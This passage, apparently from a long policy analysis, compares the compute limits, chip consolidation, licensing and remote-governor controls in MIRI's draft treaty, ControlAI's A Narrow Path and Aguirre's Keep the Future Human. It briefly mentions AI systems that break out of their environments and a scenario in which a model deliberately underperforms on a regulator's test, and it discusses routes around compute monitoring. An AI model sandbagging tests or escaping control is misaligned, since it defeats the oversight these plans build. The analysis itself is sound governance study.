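That is a good argument about hobbyists, but other chip owners are closer to the limit. MIRI's *Summary* compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the limit would mostly affect universities, start-ups and medium-sized companies. MIRI doesn't mention these groups when it discusses the effect on the public. They wouldn't lose their chips, but many would have to send them to another site.

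MIRI says it chose a limit of sixteen partly because lower limits become increasingly infeasible to enforce. It expects that a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and that one with 10,000 would probably be fairly easy too. It is unsure about 1,000, and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100. It expects enforcing a limit of sixteen to be challenging, and its post on the training thresholds concedes that a cluster of sixteen H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

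If ease of enforcement were the main consideration, these remarks would suggest a limit somewhere between 100 and 1,000. MIRI says it chose not to give monitoring much weight. In effect, it would accept that some clusters of sixteen to a hundred go undetected in return for making them illegal, so that their owners have a reason to declare them and their employees have a violation to report. MIRI also thinks the limit might eventually have to come down to eight, a change the technical body could propose.

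MIRI thinks a limit of sixteen H100-equivalents is plausibly enough to stop AI from becoming more capable, as long as the ban on research holds. It expects that any training someone could do on that much hardware in a realistic time would pose minimal risk. The only evidence for this is that models trained with around 10^22 FLOP had so far seemed harmless.

### What the owner of a covered cluster must do

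Under the draft treaty, a university with 24 H100s in its computer science building would have to declare them to its government, which would enter them in an international register within 120 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The government would have to update the register at least every 90 days.

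The university would then probably have to move the chips. Scher and colleagues want clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents moved into a manageable number of secure facilities. Data centres with more than 10,000 could usually stay where they are if the operator could install cameras, tamper-proof equipment and physical security. Whether clusters between those sizes had to move would presumably depend on how easy the site was to secure. Inspectors should be able to reach any facility within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

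The university would still own its 24 chips after consolidation and could use them over the internet, as cloud customers already use chips in distant data centres. Governments could also offer to buy the chips, or give benefits such as subsidised electricity to owners who cooperate. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take chips for public purposes under the Fifth Amendment if it compensated the owners.

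The university would still lose some control over its chips if it used them remotely. To move them to another site, it would have to give 14 days' notice and, under the agreement, get approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction, and the university would need permission to salvage the parts.

Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power consumption and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to see whether the results matched. Running existing models would remain legal, and so would small training runs. If inspectors couldn't determine what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

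The treaty does not limit the size of a monitored cluster. A company with 100,000 H100s could keep them all, even though they could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so enforcement depends on inspectors noticing a prohibited run very quickly or making one technically impossible. One option is to slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does. The technical body could also limit the chips' FLOP/s, but neither text sets a limit on the speed of a running model.

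Scher and colleagues admit that if these clusters are allowed to exist, a country that abandoned the agreement might be able to use its chips to build a superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and because they thought a less burdensome plan was more likely to be adopted.

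Of the eight proposals compared in Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU*, only MIRI's agreement requires owners to bring their chips together in monitored facilities. MIRI thinks the only other feasible option today would be to destroy the chips, since they lack the security features inspectors would need to monitor them remotely. In 2025 it estimated that reliable versions of these features were two to five years away. Koopmanschap and Barten add that consolidation lets an operator cut the power to every chip in a facility from one point. They expect a complete shutdown to work even when every subtler form of monitoring has failed.

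### Loose chips and the timetable

Owners may keep smaller sets of chips outside the monitored facilities if they do not combine or network them into a covered cluster, move them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Owners also may not split up a covered cluster to get under the limit. For example, the university could not avoid its duties by sending eight of its 24 H100s to another campus.

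Governments would have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale of loose chips, and MIRI suggests monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent. It does not propose registering every chip. It doesn't expect many chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the covered clusters, and it hopes whistleblowers will report new clusters built from loose chips.

Both texts give governments 120 days to find, list and consolidate every covered cluster. MIRI also suggests a staged alternative, in which governments would bring in data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents during the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 during the next thirty, then continue with smaller ones. An appendix to the agreement sets out a different timetable:

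- Day 1: clusters with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents
- Day 10: clusters with more than 1,000
- Day 100: clusters with more than 100
- Year 2: all remaining covered clusters

The largest clusters come first because they can reach the training cap soonest, are easiest to find and contain most of the world's AI chips. The appendix allows two years for clusters between sixteen and a hundred H100-equivalents, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline. Owners would have to report these clusters from the start, so the two years may be a forecast of how long authorities would need to find unreported ones.

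The delay matters most at the top of that range. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 117 days, so it could complete six prohibited runs in two years. MIRI acknowledges that a staged approach might give states more opportunities to hide chips, but defends the approach by citing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were difficult to detect.

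### The case for sixty-four chips

When MIRI announced the agreement, one reader objected that sixteen was too low. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The reader rounded an H100's 16-bit speed to 10^15 FLOP/s, assumed 50% utilisation, and found that sixteen of them would need about 1,980 years to match such a run. Since runs of that size hadn't caused a catastrophe, the reader thought it would be enough if an unmonitored cluster took about fifty years to reach the same level. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the requirement falls to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the limit comes out at about 64 H100s:

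**64 × 10^15 × 0.50 = 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s**

**(5 × 10^25) ÷ (3.2 × 10^16) ≈ 1.6 billion seconds, or about 50 years**

MIRI replied that most of the disagreement came from their different targets. The reader wanted to keep unmonitored clusters from reaching the existing frontier, while MIRI wants to keep them below 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times lower. MIRI also recommended using the H100's 8-bit speed, which would cut the fifty years to twenty-five. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s would reach the training cap in about six months, which is a practical length for a training run, so anyone who accepts the cap has a good reason to reject a threshold of 64.

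The allowance for better algorithms is also small. Another commenter noted that algorithms had improved far more than tenfold over the previous fifty years. At the threefold annual rate that MIRI cites, a tenfold improvement takes just over two years. The reader's limit would last fifty years only if the research ban prevented nearly all further progress.

MIRI's reply doesn't show that the limit has to be sixteen, though. Another way to choose a limit is to use Epoch AI's estimate that training runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense. On MIRI's assumptions, about 43 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in nine months. At 20% utilisation, it would take about 107. A limit of forty would therefore make it uneconomic for developers to reach the training cap, and it would spare some university laboratories from moving their chips. It would do less to stop a government or a determined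 group that was willing to wait, because they could finish a prohibited run in under ten months. With sixteen H100s the run would take two years, which would leave more time to detect it.

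## A Narrow Path: licensing by computing speed

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, would allow far more hardware than MIRI's draft treaty. A company could own about a hundred H100s without a licence, and with one it could have about ten thousand in a single data centre. The cap on training is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, wrote the plan with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, and the group first published it in October 2024. Miotti is as worried about superintelligence as Yudkowsky and Soares are, but he wants most other AI development to continue, and he expects AI to change work and education enormously even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

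### Twenty years without superintelligence

The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries pass laws and set up regulators to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that those laws don't collapse once countries start competing. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence well enough to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

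In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti calls the twenty years a forcing function, because a definite number made it possible to check whether all the plan's measures together would hold for that long. Measures that help only a little would have been enough for a vaguer goal. Twenty years also leaves room for slow governments and plans that overrun. The plan estimates that superintelligence could arrive in three to fifteen years, so the halt would have to outlast even the slowest of those forecasts.

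A Narrow Path puts licensing in Phase 0, alongside bans on three kinds of AI: systems that improve other AIs, systems that can break out of the environment their developers put them in, and "unbounded" systems, whose abilities the developer can't predict before deployment. AlphaFold and a network trained only on cancer scans are both easy to bound. Both would also count as tool AI under Aguirre's definition, but Miotti thinks developers could in principle bound a general system too. He regards computing power as the best available proxy for how capable an AI will be, but doesn't want to rely on it alone.

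### The four numbers

*How to Catch a GPU* lists four thresholds for the plan, citing the edition of April 2025:

| What the limit measures | Licence required from | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation in a training run | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Speed of hardware | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 101 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,100 H100s) |
| Speed of a running model | none listed | none listed |

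The comparison lists both hardware figures as "processing speed" but doesn't specify what hardware they cover. Miotti describes a limit on the total computing power of each data centre, so the upper figure applies to all the chips at a site, whether they are used to train a model or to serve customers. The lower figure presumably does too. At $30,000 a chip, licensing would start at about $3 million of H100s and the prohibition at about $300 million.

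A single rack of newer chips can exceed the lower threshold. NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 rack runs at about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so anyone who bought one would need a licence. Fifty-five of these racks would fall just below the upper limit.

Miotti once favoured much lower numbers. He and Akash Wasil proposed a cap of 10^21 FLOP in their draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

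### What the licences require

A developer planning a run of 10^25 FLOP or more would need a licence and the authority's approval before training began. The operator of a data centre at or above 10^17 FLOP/s would also need a licence. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the plan includes on-site inspectors, a register of chip locations, reports on computing use, and "know your customer" checks, which require cloud companies to find out who is renting their chips. Operators would not have to move their hardware. A university with 24 H100s, which MIRI would require to consolidate its chips, could keep them where they are under this plan and wouldn't need a licence.

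A third permit, the Application License, has no FLOP threshold and covers modifications that increase what a model can do. A start-up that fine-tuned an existing model to make it much better at writing software would need one, even if the extra training took an afternoon on a few chips. This avoids the weakness of MIRI's cap on post-training, which a small unmonitored cluster could exceed. But most fine-tuning makes a model better at something. Unless the regulator sets a minimum improvement that requires a license, a great many small companies could have to apply.

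Before deployment, the developer would also need a valid safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe for its intended use. Miotti puts the burden of proof on the developer and leaves the method open. For instance, a company might show that its model was never trained on any chemistry and so couldn't help with chemical weapons. Regulators could stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently, have a team dismissed or prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

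Under *A Narrow Path*, the authorities could call on the developer or the compute provider to shut a model down in an emergency. One reader on LessWrong worried that companies would hesitate because a shutdown costs them money, and suggested letting the regulator shut models down itself and letting companies sue if a shutdown was needless. The reader then noticed that the plan also discusses controls built into chips, and guessed that relying on companies was a temporary measure. Even so, the plan would rely on them at the start, when nobody would have any practice with emergency shutdowns.

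### Breakout time

Miotti justifies limiting the size of data centres with an idea from nuclear arms control called breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a bomb after deciding to break its commitments. Capping the size of every data centre would let governments calculate the equivalent for AI. Anyone trying to exceed the training cap would have to smuggle in more chips or wait for years. Governments could impose the size limit straight away, since it doesn't depend on monitoring devices inside the chips.

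His claim holds up on the listed numbers. At 40% utilisation, the largest legal data centre would take almost eight years to reach the cap:

**10^27 ÷ (10^19 × 0.40) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 7.9 years**

Even at perfect utilisation, a data centre with the 10,100 H100s allowed would take 3.2 years to finish a 10^27 FLOP training run. The two lower thresholds have the same ratio, so a data centre just small enough to avoid a licence would take equally long to reach 10^25 FLOP, the point at which a training run itself needs a licence. The match looks deliberate, though Miotti doesn't mention it in the interview. To finish a 10^27 FLOP run in nine months, a developer breaking the limit would need about 107,000 H100s, and the extra chips would be hard to hide from an inspector.

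For a company confined to one data centre, the hardware limit is also much stricter than the training cap. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap, so a developer with a licence could legally repeat one. But the run would take about four years in a data centre of the maximum size, far beyond Epoch AI's economic limit of about nine months. In nine months the site could perform a little under 10^26 FLOP, less than a tenth of the cap.

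A company with ten data centres of the maximum size could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days by running them together at the same utilisation. Miotti argues that slow connections make training across many sites inefficient, and that inspections and sanctions would deal with anyone who tried it anyway. That is a fair answer to evasion, but if each site is within the limit and the run has a licence, it isn't clear that the company has broken any rule. ControlAI could close this gap by adopting MIRI's rule for networked chips.

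These figures also depend on numerical precision, which *How to Catch a GPU* does not specify. If the authority rated GB200s by their 16-bit speed while a developer trained in 4-bit arithmetic, the eight years could shrink to two.

In the interview, Miotti explains why data centres should have a size limit, but not why the limit is 10^19 FLOP/s or why licensing starts at 10^17. He says only that the limit is pretty high. The 10^25 FLOP threshold for a training licence matches the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and *A Narrow Path* may simply have adopted that figure. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that Miotti and his co-authors considered counting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, but preferred training computation because it is easier to monitor.

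High thresholds also have a political advantage. When the interviewer objected that a worldwide prohibition sounds authoritarian, Miotti replied that people are not allowed to build nuclear weapons in their backyards either. He added that controlling a few large sites now would take much less surveillance than controlling dangerous AI after it had spread to every home. This argument supports ControlAI's thresholds better than MIRI's, because a limit of sixteen H100s would require inspecting far more sites.

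### When training gets cheaper

Another LessWrong reader thought the plan's main weakness was that regulating large data centres doesn't easily stop people from finding better algorithms. ControlAI has since used much the same argument against somebody else's proposal, a US ban on new data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose the ban partly because companies would put the money into algorithms and run stronger models on the hardware they already have. They cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who found that OpenAI's GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs around $73. Cheaper computing must account for some of that drop, but the rest is a problem for any limit set at a fixed number of FLOP. At the threefold annual improvement MIRI cites, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over four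 years, and the plan has to hold for twenty.

Some strong models already fall below the thresholds. The developer of DeepSeek-V3, for example, wouldn't have needed a training licence at all.

Miotti's remedy is to test AIs against people who work remotely. If a model outperformed them at the same tasks, the regulator would treat it as if it had crossed a compute threshold, however little computation went into it. This is sensible, and it would also catch gains from using more computation per answer, which Miotti says a training threshold captures badly. But the test can only be run on a finished model, a problem MIRI wanted to avoid by limiting computation. Much is also still undefined, including which jobs count and in how many of them an AI has to outperform people. Miotti wants governments to start working out the benchmarks and expects the first attempts to be imperfect.

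The ban on AIs that improve other AIs is meant to slow algorithmic progress. It applies to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. The authors told a critic on LessWrong that this leaves most innocuous software untouched. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system is a found system, so the rule is still fairly onerous. Miotti would let a company use AI to transcribe its meetings, but wouldn't let GPT-4 help considerably with building GPT-5. He leaves the cases in between to the courts. Researchers could still improve algorithms by hand, whereas MIRI would ban much of that research too. ControlAI's thresholds would therefore probably need lowering sooner than MIRI's if both started at the same level.

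### GUARD, the exception

The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) could do more advanced work than private companies. It would be an international laboratory loosely modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, with the kind of security governments use for military secrets. A separate International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would track the world's computing power and check that each country enforced its licences. Aguirre describes the arrangement as more centralised and prohibitory than his own.

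GUARD is partly meant to give countries a reason to join. Once it had shown that a system was safe, member countries would share the benefits. The interviewer asked whether a country like Nigeria would receive them, given that an AI able to design medicines could also help design a pathogen. Miotti conceded that this danger would remain. He said some results might go only to member governments and not to the public. That makes the offer less attractive, especially to a country with little influence over what GUARD releases.

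Miotti doesn't say in the interview how far above the thresholds GUARD could go. GUARD would need an exemption from the hardware limit as well as the training cap, or its own runs would take years. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's earlier treaty proposal also set up a joint laboratory, but it prohibited training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP unconditionally. Without a similar ceiling, GUARD would have a monopoly on training above 10^27 FLOP, and the safety of that training would depend on how well GUARD was run.

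### Regulators in China

The plan relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay from a policy hackathon that ControlAI helped host, argues that China's political system can't produce such regulators. In the essay's scenario, China signs the treaty and its regulators start out in good faith. Under pressure from officials and companies, they accept an under-reported training run, then a test on which a model deliberately underperformed. Eventually a leading laboratory is heading for superintelligence, and the regulator is either unaware or complicit. The essay cites China's attempts to regulate its power sector independently in the early 2000s as a precedent. It also cites a 2025 report that found enforcement of the country's AI rules "selective and uneven".

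Local governments could undermine licensing even if the national regulator enforced it. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province with a prized AI company might protect it from inspections in similar ways. The essay also describes a laboratory that trains several pieces of a model, each below the threshold, and then merges them, but it doesn't show that the merged model would be much more capable than its parts.

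The author doesn't think a treaty with China is hopeless, and suggests that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacle. The author proposes asking for competence and verifiability instead of insisting on independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way, with international inspectors visiting sites alongside Chinese agencies that are part of Party-led ministries.

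Bilge and Kasten gave feedback on a draft of the essay, but ControlAI doesn't seem to have published a reply. An obvious reply is that the essay examines Phase 0, while the international commission that would check on national regulators arrives in Phase 1. That answers only part of the criticism, because international inspectors could monitor the few sites near 10^19 FLOP/s but would mostly have to trust the local regulator's paperwork for a licensed room with a hundred H100s. A captured regulator could also do a lot of damage before Phase 1 began.

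The essay's last concern is that China will have less reason to stay in the treaty as it learns to make its own advanced chips, so the incentives need to be in place from the start. Leahy and Alfour have moved partway towards this by supporting agreements based on thresholds that take effect only once enough countries have joined, backed by export controls on any country that builds data centres above a certain size. They support a country banning superintelligence on its own, but they regard a ban on new data centres in one country as unilateral disarmament. By that reasoning, the United States could start licensing data centres now, but the 10^19 FLOP/s limit would have to wait until China joined.

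## Keep the Future Human: reporting at 10^18 FLOP/s and a cap at 10^20

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, would limit how much computation can go into a model and how fast a model can run, but not how many chips a company may own. Aguirre wants governments to prevent superintelligence and "full" AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work by itself, at or above the level of top experts. Most other AI would stay legal, with rules that get stricter the closer a system comes to AGI. He says he would also support *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

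The essay Keep the Future Human gives its main thresholds in its eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*. The *Appendixes* give an example of how to enforce them, which adds a threshold for hardware.

| What the threshold measures | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation used to train a model | 10^25 FLOP | Developer must report it |
| Speed of a running model | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | Developer must report it |
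| Speed of a cluster with fast connections | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | Operator needs regular permission from a remote "governor" |
| Total computation behind a model | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Speed of a running model | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 101,000 H100s) | Prohibited |

*Keep the Future Human* uses 10^18 FLOP/s as the threshold for two requirements. Reporting depends on the speed at which a single model runs, while the need for the governor's permission depends on the size of the whole cluster. Suppose a company has 2,000 H100s on a fast network and rents them to forty customers, each of whom runs a separate model on fifty chips. Each model runs far below the reporting threshold, but the cluster is large enough to need permission.

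Developers would start by reporting good-faith estimates every quarter. The requirements would tighten in stages until every model output carried a cryptographically signed record of the computation behind it. Aguirre also wants estimates of each output's energy use and monetary cost.

### What the 10^20 limit leaves legal

The revoked US order also used 10^20 FLOP/s, but as a reporting threshold for clusters. Aguirre's limit applies to the computation going into one model's output, so a data centre can far exceed 10^20 FLOP/s if it serves many separate models.

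A data centre with a million H100s has a peak speed of about 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times the cap. If it runs 10,000 separate copies of a model for different customers, each copy uses a hundred chips and runs at about 10^17 FLOP/s, which is a thousandth of the cap and too slow to require a report. The company would break the law only if it used more than about a tenth of its chips for a single system. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit the data centre because its speed is a hundred times that plan's limit for one site.

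Copies that work together are a harder case. Aguirre wants the limit to apply to an AI system made up of connected neural networks and other software. If the 10,000 copies divided up a research project and read each other's results, they would presumably count as one system running at up to 10^21 FLOP/s. The same chips could therefore be legal or illegal depending on whether the copies were working together, and an inspector counting racks wouldn't see any difference.

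His suggested shortcut for measuring a model's speed makes this worse. For a model that runs steadily, he would use the total speed of the cluster it runs on. That works when the cluster runs one model for one purpose, but it would greatly overstate the speed of a model whose copies serve thousands of unrelated customers. A regulator would need a rule for dividing the cluster, and the essay doesn't include one.

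### Counting the computation behind an answer

Aguirre counts computation by starting from an output, such as an answer to a question, and working backwards. He includes every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different, and calls this set the compute causal graph. It contains the operations used to answer the question, train the model, and prepare its training data. If another AI generated some of the data, that AI's training counts too. The count stops where a human has made a significant change to the input. When it is unclear whether a computation had any influence, the developer has to include it.

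Keep the Future Human defines three quantities on this basis:

- **Training Compute** is all the computation behind a neural network, including data preparation and fine-tuning.
- **Output Compute** is all the computation behind one output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed to it.
- **Inference Compute Rate** is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last one. A system that performs 3 × 10^19 operations to produce its next output, 30 seconds after the previous one, has a rate of 10^18 FLOP/s.

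When developers use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, the method adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total. Suppose the large model took 8 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one took another 10^24. The small model's total is then slightly more than 8 × 10^26 FLOP, even though its own training took far less and it may run on a few chips. Without this rule, a developer could transfer much of a powerful model's ability to a small one and report only the compute used to train the small one.

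The chapter applies the 10^27 FLOP limit to all the computation that goes into an output, while the appendixes apply it to Training Compute. Under the chapter's version, two models that are each within the limit could exceed it when used together. If each took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train and one checked the other's work, the total for the result would be at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. A model that kept building on its own outputs at the maximum speed would also reach the limit in 116 days, unless a human stepped in and reset the count.

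That human reset is the hardest part of the definition to apply. A researcher who rewrites an AI's draft has presumably made a significant change, but a lot of editing falls between that and correcting the spelling, which would not count. People have also posted a great deal of unedited chatbot text on the web. Taken literally, the definition would add the chatbot's training compute to the total of any later model trained on that text, and nobody could trace all of the text.

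Keep the Future Human also doesn't count the compute used to train discarded models if a human chose which model to keep. A company could therefore use several times 10^27 FLOP looking for the best model, as long as each attempt stayed under the limit. If a program made the choice, the discarded models presumably would count, because their results affected which model was kept.

Aguirre describes the definitions as an example and accepts that regulators would need good approximations. He wants standards bodies to write the detailed rules, starting with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and then international organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published guidelines, but he notes that they are less precise than his proposal and leave out more of the computation.

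### A thousand H100s or a hundred B200s

In a footnote, Aguirre says that 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds "very roughly" to a model running on about 1,000 H100s, or on about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, which would cost around $5 million. By these figures, one B200 is equivalent to about ten H100s. The B200 belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the GB200.

The H100 figure is right for 16-bit arithmetic, since at NVIDIA's rating without sparsity 10^18 FLOP/s takes 1,011 chips. The B200 figure doesn't fit the same precision. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU*, a guide for people who buy and sell the company's servers, lists the B200 at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. That is less than two and a half times the H100's speed, and the conversion comes out at:

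**10^18 ÷ (2.25 × 10^15) ≈ 444 chips**

The number of chips needed for 10^18 FLOP/s depends on which ratings are used:

| Precision | H100s | H100s with sparsity | B200s | B200s with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,011 | 505 | 444 | 222 |
| 8-bit | 505 | 253 | 222 | 111 |
| 4-bit | none | none | 111 | 56 |

About a hundred B200s would reach 10^18 FLOP/s only in 4-bit arithmetic, or in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. NVIDIA rates its eight-chip B200 board at 72 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, or 9 × 10^15 per chip, which works out to about 111 chips. Aguirre seems to have used the 16-bit rating for the older chip and a lower-precision rating for the newer one. Elsewhere in the essay he recommends standardising on 16-bit operations, which would put his B200 figure closer to 450 chips.

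He may have been thinking of how fast the chips run models in practice. Lenovo Press advertises the B200 as up to fifteen times faster than the H100 at running very large models, partly because it supports 4-bit arithmetic. But a limit in FLOP/s counts operations, so a chip that runs a model ten times as fast doesn't necessarily count ten times as much toward the limit.

The discrepancy affects who has to report. At the $50,000 per chip that Aguirre's figures imply, it takes about $22 million of B200s to reach the reporting threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, not $5 million. A company running one model on 200 B200s would be at twice the threshold according to the footnote, but at less than half of it according to the 16-bit rating. The discrepancy also affects the prohibition, which would begin at about 44,000 B200s in 16-bit arithmetic and 11,000 in 4-bit.

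None of this changes the thresholds, and a footnote qualified by "very roughly" isn't a legal definition. But the appendixes don't specify a precision either, and they measure computation "in FLOP or other units". A government that adopted the numbers would have to choose a precision, as MIRI did for its draft treaty.

### The remote governor

The governor remotely controls whether a cluster may keep working. Under the example in the appendixes, US regulators would require makers of AI hardware to build this control into their products within about a year. The requirement would apply to any cluster with high-speed connections that can perform 10^18 FLOP/s. Unlike MIRI's draft and the revoked US order, the appendixes don't give a minimum connection speed.

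The control relies on a secret cryptographic key in each chip that the owner can't extract. The chip signs messages with the key, so the governor can tell which chip sent them. To continue computing, the cluster sends the governor a request along with data about its activity. If the governor agrees, it licenses a fixed amount of computing, and the chips stop when they have used it up unless they receive a new licence. For example, a cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would use up a licence for 10^22 FLOP in about seven hours. The governor could therefore turn a model off by not issuing a new licence. It could also keep a running total for each training run and refuse any request that would take the total past 10^27 FLOP.

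Aguirre suggests several other uses for security features in chips. A governor could estimate a chip's location by timing its signed replies, since no message can travel faster than light. A chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Chips could also prove which code and data a training run used and how much computation it took.

To limit a model's speed, the governor could give each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. A company with 500,000 H100s might have to divide them into five groups of 100,000, with each group slightly below 10^20 FLOP/s. It could use all five groups to serve customers, but it couldn't connect them at high speed. This should work well against a single huge model, because its chips have to exchange data very quickly. It would work less well against many copies of a model that cooperate by sending each other text,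 which needs very little bandwidth and could pass through ordinary computers. Aguirre's limit would cover the cooperating copies, but the governor would have to detect that they were working together.

The plan has no equivalent of the long breakout time in *A Narrow Path*, where even a data centre of the maximum size would need years to reach the training cap. Both of Aguirre's pairs of numbers have a ratio of ten million seconds:

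**10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^18 FLOP/s = 10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days**

At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the 10^20 FLOP/s cap would take about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, which is close to Epoch AI's economic limit on the length of a training run. The 10^20 cap applies to running a model, so a developer could train faster on a larger cluster. At the same utilisation, 500,000 H100s would reach 10^27 FLOP in less than two months. The training cap therefore depends on a governor that counts the FLOP used and refuses permission before the run exceeds the cap.

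According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Aguirre's plan includes kill-switches, limits on the connections between chips, approval before training and a register of where chips are. It doesn't include on-site inspectors, consolidation or a way to search for hidden chips. Leaving these out makes sense if every chip needs permission to work, because a stolen or hidden cluster would stop once its licence ran out. It makes less sense for chips already in use. Aguirre thinks existing chips have the hardware for a first version of the controls, and that manufacturers could add many of them through software updates, but an owner who wanted to avoid the controls could refuse the update. MIRI was less optimistic than Aguirre and expected reliable versions to take at least two years.

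By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips, though Aguirre is open to other arrangements. For most AI chips that company is NVIDIA, which would have to cut off its own customers when they broke the rules. Several governors could also share the job. If five of them held keys and a cluster needed signatures from four, any two could stop it by refusing to sign. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, the system would look a lot like nationalising computing power. He still prefers this to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies, which would put the most powerful models themselves under state control.

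### From an American pause to international limits

Aguirre's example begins with the US government asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would go to companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. The government would encourage other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused. Registration of runs above 10^25 FLOP and the requirements for hardware would follow within a year.

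The United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would eventually report their use directly to this agency, which could lower the limits if algorithms improved or raise them if someone showed this was safe. Countries that did not join would face export controls on advanced hardware. The initial pause covers only training, so in this example the limit on running speed would have no legal force until the agency and its members agreed on it.

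In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre says that this order depends on at least China and the United States each deciding, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. Verification can then reassure each of them that the other isn't cheating. He compares this decision to that of armies, which probably could develop genetically engineered soldiers but have chosen not to. He admits that the record is much worse when outsiders try to stop a major power from developing something it strongly wants.

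### Why he wants hard limits

Aguirre separates AI that governments must prevent from AI that they must manage. He puts runaway progress to superintelligence in the first group, and thinks prohibiting it requires a definition that leaves as little room for argument as possible. Officials can count a system's operations but have no way to measure whether it is on the verge of superintelligence. He also wants the prohibition to be international, because a company can escape a national one by moving. He puts powerful general systems that already exist in the second group, to be managed by institutions that can deal with grey areas.

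*Keep the Future Human* calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, and presents both caps as starting points that governments can adjust. The one reason it gives for choosing 10^27 FLOP is that no AI system had used that much at the time of writing. The cap was about twice as large as the biggest training runs of 2025, so it would have stopped further growth fairly soon without making any existing model illegal. That is a reasonable limit if existing models are safe enough, but the reason given doesn't show that a model just below the cap would be safe.

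Aguirre doesn't explain why he chose 10^20 FLOP/s as the cap for running a model, but other estimates in the essay suggest what it would allow. GPT-4 and similar models needed between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person, so at the cap they could run at least ten thousand times faster than a person. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, used far more computation. Aguirre estimates that it spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, which a competent person might solve in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching that speed would take around 10^20 FLOP/s. The cap would therefore limit a system as inefficient as o3 was on that test to roughly human speed, but a more efficient system could think much faster than any human.

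An earlier version of his proposal had a running limit of 10^16 FLOP/s, about the speed of ten H100s, and a training cap of 10^26 FLOP. He has since raised the running limit by a factor of ten thousand and the training cap by a factor of ten. He may have done so because the old running limit would have made reasoning models very slow. A limit that can change this much between versions isn't based on a precise estimate of where the danger starts.

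Aguirre argues that the plan is minimally invasive, because it places requirements on only a few large companies and wouldn't require the governor to see their data or models. He acknowledges that faster chips and better algorithms will make the limits harder to maintain, and he expects objections about privacy and surveillance no matter what safeguards are in place.

### Liability and safe harbours

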